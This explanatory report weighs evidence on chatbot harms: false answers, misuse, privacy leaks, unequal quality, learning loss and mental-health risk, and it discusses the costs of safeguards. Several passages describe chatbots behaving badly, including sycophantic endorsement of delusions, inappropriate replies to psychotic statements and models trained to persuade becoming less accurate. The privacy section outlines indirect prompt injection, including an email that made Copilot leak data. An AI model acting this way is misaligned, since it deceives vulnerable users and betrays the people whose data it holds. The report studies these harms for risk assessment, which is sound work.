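Forum AI found an error rate of nearly 40% on election questions, about eight times the other result. Infobae notes that AFP, the news agency that reported the figure, didn't give the number of questions or explain the scoring, so the two results can't be reconciled. A register should always state what counted as an error when it records an error rate.

The British fact-checkers Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The answers were usually right, but some changed from day to day. When the testers asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals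 on 1 August, an error that a reader would have had trouble spotting.

False answers do more damage when people don't check them. Surveys for the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* provide some evidence of how often people check. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 10% of respondents get news from chatbots each week, up from 7%, and that 44% of those users trust it. Only 4% of respondents often or always click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

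People can also reach the wrong conclusion with a chatbot that is able to give the right answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used other methods such as web search. Some chatbot users left out symptoms, and some overlooked good suggestions. The models are now old, but the result shows why testing a model alone can mislead us about how well the product works. Nobody has a reliable count of people injured by acting on a chatbot's false answer.

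### Misuse

When someone misuses a chatbot to cause harm, the chatbot may do exactly what the user wants. The victims are usually other people, so user satisfaction surveys won't reveal the problem.

Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fraud. Bengio and colleagues call these harms well documented but find little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The risk that chatbots add is even harder to estimate, because fraudsters could already write convincing emails without them.

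The evidence on hacking has moved from tests to real attacks. In 2024, NIST cited reports that models had found some software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit them. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite security analyses in which AI companies described criminals and state-linked groups using their tools in real operations. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude's coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It added that the model had sometimes invented results, which hindered the attackers. Such reports are valuable, but each company sees only its own users and chooses what to publish.

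The evidence on biological and chemical weapons still comes from tests. The studies NIST reviewed found that models offered minimal help beyond a search engine. In 2025, however, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. This does not show that the models give such help, and researchers have since run a randomised laboratory trial to examine the question directly. A mass-casualty attack planned with a chatbot remains conjecture, but it stays on the register because of its severity.

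Persuasion is easier to study. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Training and instructions meant to make the models more persuasive did so, but also made them less accurate. Participants knew they were in a study and had agreed to talk, and campaigns can't count on voters agreeing to do the same.

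A chatbot can also influence people without anyone intending it. NPR reports that some have given users lists of candidates to vote for. In a Forum AI analysis of more than 3,100 questions, published in May 2026, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while those from Grok leaned right. The analysis also found that 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT, although citing an outlet does not necessarily mean endorsing its claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes more favourable results from a test by NPR and NewsGuard, which used false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. None of these studies shows that a chatbot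 changed the result of an election.

### Privacy and security

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the companies store many of those conversations, which can then be exposed. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. In 2025 conversations that users had shared by link appeared in Google searches. The users had ticked a box that allowed this, but not all of them understood what it did, and OpenAI then removed the option. Also in 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, although users may reasonably expect deleted conversations to be erased.

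Other privacy risks come from the model itself. Researchers have made models reproduce personal information from their training data, and NIST warns that a model may also combine scattered details to infer sensitive facts that nobody disclosed. A wrong inference can do harm too, for instance if an employer believes it. Most of the evidence comes from deliberate attacks in tests, and little of it shows how often ordinary users are affected.

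An attacker can also steer a chatbot by planting a hostile instruction in a web page, email or document that it reads. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and it matters more as chatbots become agents. A chatbot that can only reply may give the user a misleading answer, but one that can also read the user's email and send messages may pass private data to the attacker. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned against combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these blocks this way of stealing data.

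In June 2025 the company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's workplace Copilot leak company data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Large-scale theft through personal agents is still hypothetical, though it would require no new technique.

### Unequal treatment and quality

A chatbot can treat people unequally by stereotyping them or by working less well for some of them. OpenAI examined stereotyping in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which reused real ChatGPT requests and changed only the user's name. Fewer than 1% of the resulting differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype. This result is reassuring but limited, because a language model did most of the grading and a name reveals much less about a person than months of stored conversation.

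Differences between languages may be larger. In the study by the EBU and BBC, the share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67% depending on the broadcaster. Each broadcaster had only about 120 answers, and some journalists may have marked more strictly than others, so this is weak evidence about any particular language. A simpler count showed that chatbots included source links more reliably in English than in other languages.

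The same answer can also be more dangerous for some people than for others. Instructions for fixing a ceiling light alone in the dark are much riskier for an 80-year-old with poor balance than for a younger adult. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 500 risky requests involving older people. A response passed only if it recognised the age-related danger and avoided enabling it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 89.8% of the time, GPT-5.1 56.2% and GPT-4.1 mini 22.6%. When asked directly whether the requests were unsafe for older people, most models flagged at least 60% of them, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain many of the failures.

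The standard was strict, and most of GPT-5.1's failures were partial. A language model also wrote most of the requests, and real users may not mention their age. But Fan and colleagues cite a real case in which a cognitively impaired 76-year-old died in 2025 after a chatbot "partner" persuaded him to travel alone.

Whether poorer service counts as harm depends on what it is compared with. A Georgian speaker who gets worse answers than an English speaker may still be better off than with no chatbot. NIST concentrates on cases where the system leaves someone worse off than if it didn't exist. That can happen when people trust a chatbot equally in every language although it is less reliable in theirs. NIST's test is sensible for injury, but a public service could pass it while giving some citizens much worse help than others, so a register should also record the gap in quality.

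### Effects that no single conversation shows

When a pupil asks a chatbot to solve an equation and hands in its correct solution, nothing in the conversation looks wrong. The harm appears when the pupil sits an exam without the chatbot and can't solve similar equations.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested how chatbots affect learning among nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, built on GPT-4, did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in the exam that followed. A second version withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had prepared. Its users did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were about the same as those of pupils with no chatbot. This is good evidence of a short-term effect in one subject at one school. It is much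 less certain whether years of use harm adults by weakening their reasoning or writing, partly because losing a skill they no longer need may not matter much.

Chatbots may also narrow the range of news a whole population reads. The British think tank IPPR collected more than 2,500 links from answers to 100 news queries in late 2025. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that, on average, 34% of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single outlet. The BBC dominated in Google's AI Overviews but didn't appear in ChatGPT or Gemini, which cited the Guardian most. If hundreds of millions of people get their news this way and few click through, smaller publishers could lose the readers who fund their reporting and close, though this is a prediction and IPPR measured only the concentration of citations.

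A fault in a popular model can affect every product built on it at once, whereas a doctor's mistaken belief misleads only that doctor's patients.

### Ranking the harms for two products

Suppose one company offers a homework helper to secondary pupils and another offers a medical adviser to adult patients, both using the same language model. Each harm in the register below has a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for severity, and its total is the two multiplied together. The scores are illustrative judgments, and the totals only rank the harms, so a total of 12 doesn't mean twice as much harm as 6.

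| Harm and cause | People affected | Path to injury | Evidence | Main uncertainty | Homework helper | Medical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened skills, because the chatbot does the work | Pupils; patients who stop judging for themselves | User practises less, then does worse alone | School experiment | Whether the loss lasts | 4 × 3 = 12 (1st) | 2 × 2 = 4 (4th) |
| False answer, because the model fills a gap with plausible text | Anyone who can't check it | User believes the answer and acts on it | Error rates in tests; surveys of trust | How often people act on errors | 4 × 2 = 8 (2nd) | 3 × 5 = 15 (1st) |
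| Unequal quality, from thin training data or missed context | Speakers of less common languages; older patients | User trusts an answer that is worse or riskier for them | Mostly tests; a few incidents | Size of the gap in real use | 3 × 2 = 6 (3rd) | 3 × 4 = 12 (2nd) |
| Exposed information, through a leak or hostile instruction | Users and people they mention | Private details reach a stranger, employer or fraudster | Some real leaks; demonstrated attacks | Incidents nobody reports | 2 × 2 = 4 (4th) | 2 × 4 = 8 (3rd) |
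| Misuse for fraud or hacking, because the model supplies the skill | Mostly outsiders | User gets help, then attacks someone | Companies' reports of real cases | How much the chatbot added | 1 × 3 = 3 (5th) | 1 × 3 = 3 (5th) |

False answers move to the top of the list for the medical adviser, even though their likelihood score is lower, because a wrong dose can kill a patient, whereas a wrong date in an essay might lose a student a mark. Weakened skills fall from first to fourth because most patients aren't trying to become doctors. Exposed information matters more when it contains diagnoses.

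Misuse ranks last for both, but only if the products refuse requests outside their subject. The row also leaves out weapons of mass destruction. A five-point scale can't distinguish a likelihood of one in 100 from one in a billion, so a score calculated from it would be meaningless. The developer of the underlying model needs to list the risk from these weapons separately, whatever the two companies conclude about their products.

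The order can also change with the design. If the homework helper gives hints instead of answers, as the better version in the Turkish experiment did, the likelihood of weakened skills might fall from 4 to 2. The total for that harm would then drop from 12 to 6, and false answers would become the company's first concern.

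## Estimating a rare harm among a billion users: mental health

A score from 1 to 5 can rank the harms from one product, but it doesn't show how many people are hurt. For most harms, nobody could give that number. Mental health comes closest, because OpenAI has published estimates of how many users are in distress, psychiatrists have searched patients' records, and researchers have run experiments. But even here, careless arithmetic can make an estimate wrong by a factor of several hundred.

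### OpenAI's percentages, converted into people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time and 1.2 billion by late September 2026.

| What OpenAI counted in one week | Share of users | People at 800 million | People at 1.2 billion |
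|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (extreme, sometimes reckless energy) | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of sign, so adding them up would overcount people. At 800 million users, between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people fall in at least one row.

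The last column assumes that the percentages haven't changed since October 2025. That would be wrong if the 400 million additional users confide in ChatGPT more, or less, than earlier users did, or if people in general have changed what they tell it. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods and users changed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody outside the company has checked even the original percentages.

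Estimates also depend on whether they count users, conversations or messages. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages. That is a third of the share it found for users, even though it used a broader definition for messages, presumably because people in crisis also send many messages about other things.

The people in the table have not necessarily been harmed by ChatGPT. The number of users in distress is different from the number who get a bad answer, and from the number who end up worse off because of the chatbot. Someone who types out a suicide plan and receives a kind reply with a helpline number is in distress but has had a good answer. Someone else may get a bad answer and ignore it. A third person may show no sign of distress at first and develop a delusion over weeks of conversation, so the people harmed may include some whom OpenAI would not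 have counted at the start.

### How much distress to expect without chatbots

ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so some would be suicidal in any week even if it had no effect on anybody. The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health estimated that about 5% of American adults seriously thought about suicide during 2023 and about 1.4% made a plan.

OpenAI's 0.15% is lower than these figures, but it covers a week and they cover a year. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If entirely different people showed signs each week, it would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. The weekly figure would match the survey's 1.4% if each person affected showed signs in five or six weeks of the year, which is plausible.

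Even that match wouldn't prove much, because Americans in the survey answered direct questions about suicide, while OpenAI can count only what people around the world choose to type. Many people do confide in chatbots. Surveys that Diel and colleagues cite put the share of users who turn to chatbots for mental health at 24% to 48.7%. OpenAI's estimate is therefore compatible with ChatGPT users being about as suicidal as everybody else, or somewhat more or less so.

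The same caution applies to psychosis. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is only one of the illnesses that cause psychosis. The possible signs of psychosis or mania found in one user in 1,400 could therefore have appeared even if chatbots caused none of them.

### Why most alarms about a rare condition are false

Detecting rare distress is harder than it sounds. Suppose an automated detector reads the conversations of a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk of suicide. It finds 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented and are generous to the detector.

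| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

The detector raises about 11,400 flags, and 12.5% of them are correct. People who aren't at risk outnumber people at risk by more than 600 to one, so the 1% it flags wrongly are a much larger group than the 95% of at-risk people it flags correctly. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the rate of false alarms from 1% to about 0.14% without missing any more people at risk.

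Across 1.2 billion users, this detector would raise 13.7 million flags a week. About 12 million would be wrong, and it would still miss 90,000 people at risk. If a person spent five minutes checking each flag, the company would need about 28,500 full-time staff. Whether these errors are tolerable depends on how the company responds to a flag. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does very little harm, while sending the police to that person's home could do real damage.

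Tests in clinics can make detectors look much better than they would be on ordinary chatbot traffic. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* compares language models' symptom ratings with those of psychiatrists in interviews with cancer patients. GPT-4o found 85.7% of the clinically significant symptoms and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the others, and about 82% of its flags were right. If a detector with the same error rates screened for a condition that affects 0.15% of people, fewer than 3% of its flags would be right.

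A company that wants only a total doesn't have to report the raw number of flags. If it knows the detector's error rates, it can work back to the true share:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (1.141% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%), which is 0.15%, the true rate. But if the company believes the false alarm rate is 1.1% when it is really 1%, the formula gives about 440 people at risk instead of 1,500. If the company believes it is 0.9%, the formula gives about 2,560. An error of a tenth of a percentage point, which would be hard to notice in testing, can cut the estimate by more than two-thirds or raise it by about 70%.

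OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports, and that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Its post doesn't give the detectors' error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far off the 0.07% and 0.15% estimates might be.

### How often people in distress get a bad answer

OpenAI hasn't estimated how many users in distress receive a bad answer. It said that new safeguards had made such answers much less common, but it didn't say how common they had been.

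In tests published by OpenAI, an automated grader judged 91% of the updated GPT-5's answers satisfactory in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The other 9% can't be used to estimate how many bad answers the 1.2 million users receive each week, because OpenAI selected the test conversations for being likely to cause failures and cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians who judged the model's answers also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the uncertainty is about what counts as a bad answer.

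Independent researchers have tested ChatGPT's replies to statements typical of psychosis. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 such statements, modelled on a clinical interview for people at risk of psychosis, and paired each with an ordinary statement of similar length and style. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they entered all 158 into three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who didn't know which version had replied rated each answer as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

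All three versions did far worse on the psychotic statements. In the main analysis, the odds ratio was about 26 for the free version (95% confidence interval 12 to 54) and about 8.5 for the paid version of GPT-5. Statements expressing grandiosity or disorganised thinking got poor answers more often than statements expressing delusions.

In a preprint of the study, Shen and colleagues wrote that psychotic statements were 26 times more likely than ordinary ones to draw an inappropriate answer from the free version, and Dolan (2026) repeated the claim in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. But 26 is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of answers to ordinary statements were inappropriate, the odds would be 5 to 95, and 26 times those odds corresponds to a chance of about 58%. Inappropriate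 answers would then still be nearly 12 times as common for psychotic statements. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives the free version's odds ratio as 43, from a second analysis that looked at each version separately.

The test used one statement and one reply at a time. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that it may therefore underestimate the problem, since many reported cases involved very long conversations, in which chatbots tend to perform worse. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint on assessing chatbots' safety, describes a minority of users who drift into delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks. However, the test took place two months before OpenAI announced its new safeguards, and the company has since replaced the models. The results are good evidence that ChatGPT handled psychosis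 badly in August 2025, but they don't show how often it gives bad answers now.

### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contain

The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), was led by researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer. The team used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which the user handed moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. They call these problems disempowerment.

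About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort users' beliefs. In some, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution or users' claims to be prophets. Sycophancy was the most common cause, but the category also includes conversations in which Claude made up information, so it is wider than mental illness.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish the potential for harm from signs that it happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude wrote. They found signs of users adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because a user who later regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

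False alarms could also make the figures too high. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of these would be errors. Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a classifier could pass this check while often rating moderate cases as severe.

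The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the exact rates. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. A company that reports one average for its whole product will therefore make the risk in personal conversations look much smaller than it is.

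In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training a model on such ratings could make it more sycophantic, as OpenAI found with a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of safety here, and higher satisfaction may even indicate greater risk.

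### What psychiatrists' records show

To find patients whose illness a chatbot may have worsened, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the notes of psychiatric services in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the records covered nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients.

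According to the notes, chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Eleven cases involved worsening delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury, and five involved eating disorders, for example when a patient used a chatbot to count calories obsessively. But 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

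Neither number gives a rate of harm. Staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots, and nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used one. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, though the researchers stress that they haven't shown chatbots caused the deterioration. Some of these patients would have got worse anyway.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, they found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to have worsened. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and set off new ones in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic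 episode, so people in the early stages of the illness may be especially vulnerable.

The 0.013% reported by Bergson and colleagues measures something different from OpenAI's 0.07%, although they write that it "converges" with OpenAI's figure. Theirs is the share of patients whose doctors recorded a harmful effect at some point in more than three years. OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause. Any similarity between the two is coincidental, as is the closer match between OpenAI's figure and the Danish study's 38 in 54,000, which is also 0.07%.

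Even a patient's own doctors find it difficult to decide whether a chatbot made the patient worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports a case in which clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* explains that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis, and that such reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen delusions but can't prove that they do. Courts will face the same difficulty when families claim that chatbots contributed to suicides.

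### Experiments and surveys

An experiment can show causation if it assigns people to conditions at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

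People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so the random assignment doesn't show that the extra time caused these outcomes. A bad month, for example, could make someone lonelier and also lead them to use the chatbot more.

The first version of the paper also reported slightly better results for voice than for text, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because the expressive voice led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. A later version reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison with people who didn't use a chatbot. Average use was only about five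 minutes a day, whereas Petrova mentions a man who talked to a chatbot for up to 16 hours a day and came to believe he was living in a simulation.

Heavy use and poor mental health might go together even if chatbots did no harm, because people who are already struggling may use chatbots more. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those with signs of elevated psychosis risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI chatbots. But among people who had, 22% of the higher-risk group used them several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. The higher-risk users were also more likely to want emotional support.

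Following the same people over time helps a little. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for company or advice four months later, and people who used them more in this way tended to feel more isolated four months later. These results are consistent with isolation and chatbot use reinforcing each other, but greater use didn't predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

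Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, tried to make the comparison that Fang and colleagues couldn't. An emulated trial imitates an experiment with survey data. The researchers define the experiment they would like to run, weight the data so that frequent and infrequent users are similar at the start, and compare them later. They counted people as frequent users if they used generative AI at least several times a week, and measured depression with a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

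At follow-up, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on depression, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher). The method can't adjust for differences that the survey didn't record, and only 3,109 of the original 19,099 participants returned, so the people who became most ill may have dropped out. The data also end in January 2025 and cover depression, not psychosis or suicide. Still, this is fairly good evidence against the idea that ordinary AI use makes most adults noticeably more depressed.

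### How a zero average can hide serious harm

Perlis and colleagues add that they can't rule out harm to vulnerable people. Suppose chatbots have no effect on 999 of every 1,000 frequent users but raise the other one's questionnaire score by 10 points, enough to turn mild depression into moderately severe depression. The average would rise by 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01 points, which is too small to detect in a result that is uncertain by more than half a point in each direction. Among 100 million frequent users, 100,000 people would become seriously worse.

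The study could have missed an average rise of up to 0.59 points, the upper end of the confidence interval. A rise of that size would result if about 6% of frequent users got 10 points worse and nobody improved. The study is therefore evidence against harm on a larger scale than that, but it can't show whether one user in 1,000 is harmed. If about 15% of the people who returned were frequent users, as at the start, there were fewer than 500 of them, and the expected number of such cases would be about 0.5. The researchers also looked for groups that responded differently and found none, but a sample of this size gave them little chance of detecting such a small group.

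Benefits to some users can also hide harm to others. If one user in 100 gets 10 points worse and ten in 100 get one point better, the average change is zero. Someone who reads only the average would conclude that chatbots have no effect on mental health, even though they affected 11% of users.

There is some evidence of such benefits. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cites evaluations in which purpose-built mental health chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa seemed to ease depression and anxiety, though it describes the evidence on conversational AI as preliminary. In March 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot designed for therapy. The 210 adults in the trial had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. Those who used Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting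 list.

A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are receiving nothing. The trial's staff also monitored the conversations, which nobody does when a person confides in ChatGPT. But for many people in distress, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is nothing or a web search, so the comparison still has some relevance to them. Østergaard, who thinks chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, accepts that they may have potential in therapy but wants controlled trials as rigorous as those for other treatments.

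### From the number in distress to the number harmed

A risk manager could now try to estimate how many suicidal users ChatGPT makes worse each week. The starting point is the 1.8 million people a week who show signs of planning or intent, if OpenAI's percentage still holds. Suppose that between 1% and 10% of them get a bad answer, and that between 0.1% and 5% of those who do end up worse off because of it. These ranges are guesses, since nobody has measured either quantity in ordinary use. The estimate then runs from

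1,800,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 18 people a week

to

1,800,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 9,000 people a week.

The top of the range is 500 times the bottom, and even the top is only one two-hundredth of the number in distress. It would be wrong for a headline to treat all 1.8 million as victims of ChatGPT, or for a company to call the problem negligible because 0.15% is a small percentage.

The calculation also leaves out the people whom ChatGPT helps. If 1% of the 1.8 million felt safer after the conversation, that would be 18,000 people, twice the highest estimate of those harmed. Their relief wouldn't make up for somebody else's death, but it would be a reason to improve ChatGPT's answers instead of having it refuse to talk about suicide at all.

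Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of people who end up worse off after a bad answer, so more precise counts of users in distress would barely narrow the range. That share can't be determined from chat logs alone. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs. If such a study established the share to within a factor of two, the range would shrink from 500-fold to 20-fold, even if OpenAI's detectors didn't improve.

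## Choosing safeguards and counting their costs

OpenAI can add safeguards without knowing exactly how many people ChatGPT harms, but it needs to know how much each one helps and how much it burdens the many users who were never in danger. Account settings and filters are applied to a message before it reaches the model, and another filter may check the answer on its way back to the user. Children are the hardest users to protect because the company often doesn't know which users are children.

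### Estimating who is a child

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter mode for users aged 13 to 17. It is a collection of settings, prompts and filters that ChatGPT switches on for their accounts, not a separate app or model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it reduces exposure to harmful content about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and the model should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can block ChatGPT at certain hours and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations.

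Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 enters this mode automatically. To find children who claim to be adults, OpenAI estimates age from signals such as the topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active and the age of the account. An adult mistaken for a child can appeal through an outside company, Persona. Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يتنبأ «ChatGPT» بعمر المستخدم ويُفعّل تجربة المراهقين؟* reports that Persona may ask for a live image of the user's face, a government ID or both, and that it deletes the images within seven days without giving OpenAI a copy.

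Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, tested ChatGPT's new teen mode for its October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and spent seven days chatting about middle school, puberty and summer camps. They sent 982 such prompts, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into the teen mode.

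*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the system deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get weaker protections. The seven-day test shows that a 13-year-old with an adult account can go a week without the full protections after telling ChatGPT their age. Because the system can take longer than a week, the test can't show that age estimation never works.

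Age estimation takes some privacy from adults, because the system has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the children. Its mistakes do more harm. If it wrongly classed 1% of 800 million adults as minors (both figures are invented), eight million people would have to accept a children's product or prove their age. Requiring documents from everybody would identify more children but create a much larger collection of sensitive images. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the contractor held for reviewing age appeals. Some adults would also stop asking about abuse or illness if they had to identify themselves first.

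### Screening the message

An input filter can block a request for help with a weapon or fraud before it reaches the main model, or reroute it somewhere safer. Since 2025, OpenAI has rerouted some sensitive conversations to models that handle them better. Rerouting is milder than blocking because users flagged by mistake still get an answer.

A filter that checks one message at a time will miss danger that is clear only from earlier messages. A question about medicine may look ordinary without the knowledge that the user talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them in later conversations if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time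 and, so far, uses them only for risks of suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In long single conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave most answers unsafe, or from 60% to 90%.

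The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could make ChatGPT treat somebody as suicidal or violent in a conversation about something else, and the user may not know why. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the notes. This is good evidence that the notes don't make ordinary conversations worse, but it doesn't measure how people feel about a company keeping notes on their worst moments.

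### Training the model to answer safely

The model's training is the next safeguard against most harmful requests that pass the input filter. Developers used to train models mainly to either comply with a request or refuse it. OpenAI now also trains its models to refuse the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT wouldn't help a 13-year-old persona hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. But it recognised symptoms of physical danger and told her to see a paediatrician, advice she wouldn't have received from a flat refusal.

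OpenAI's figures from October 2025 are the most detailed any company has published on the effect of such training for people in distress. OpenAI counted undesired answers, meaning those that don't fully comply with its guidelines.

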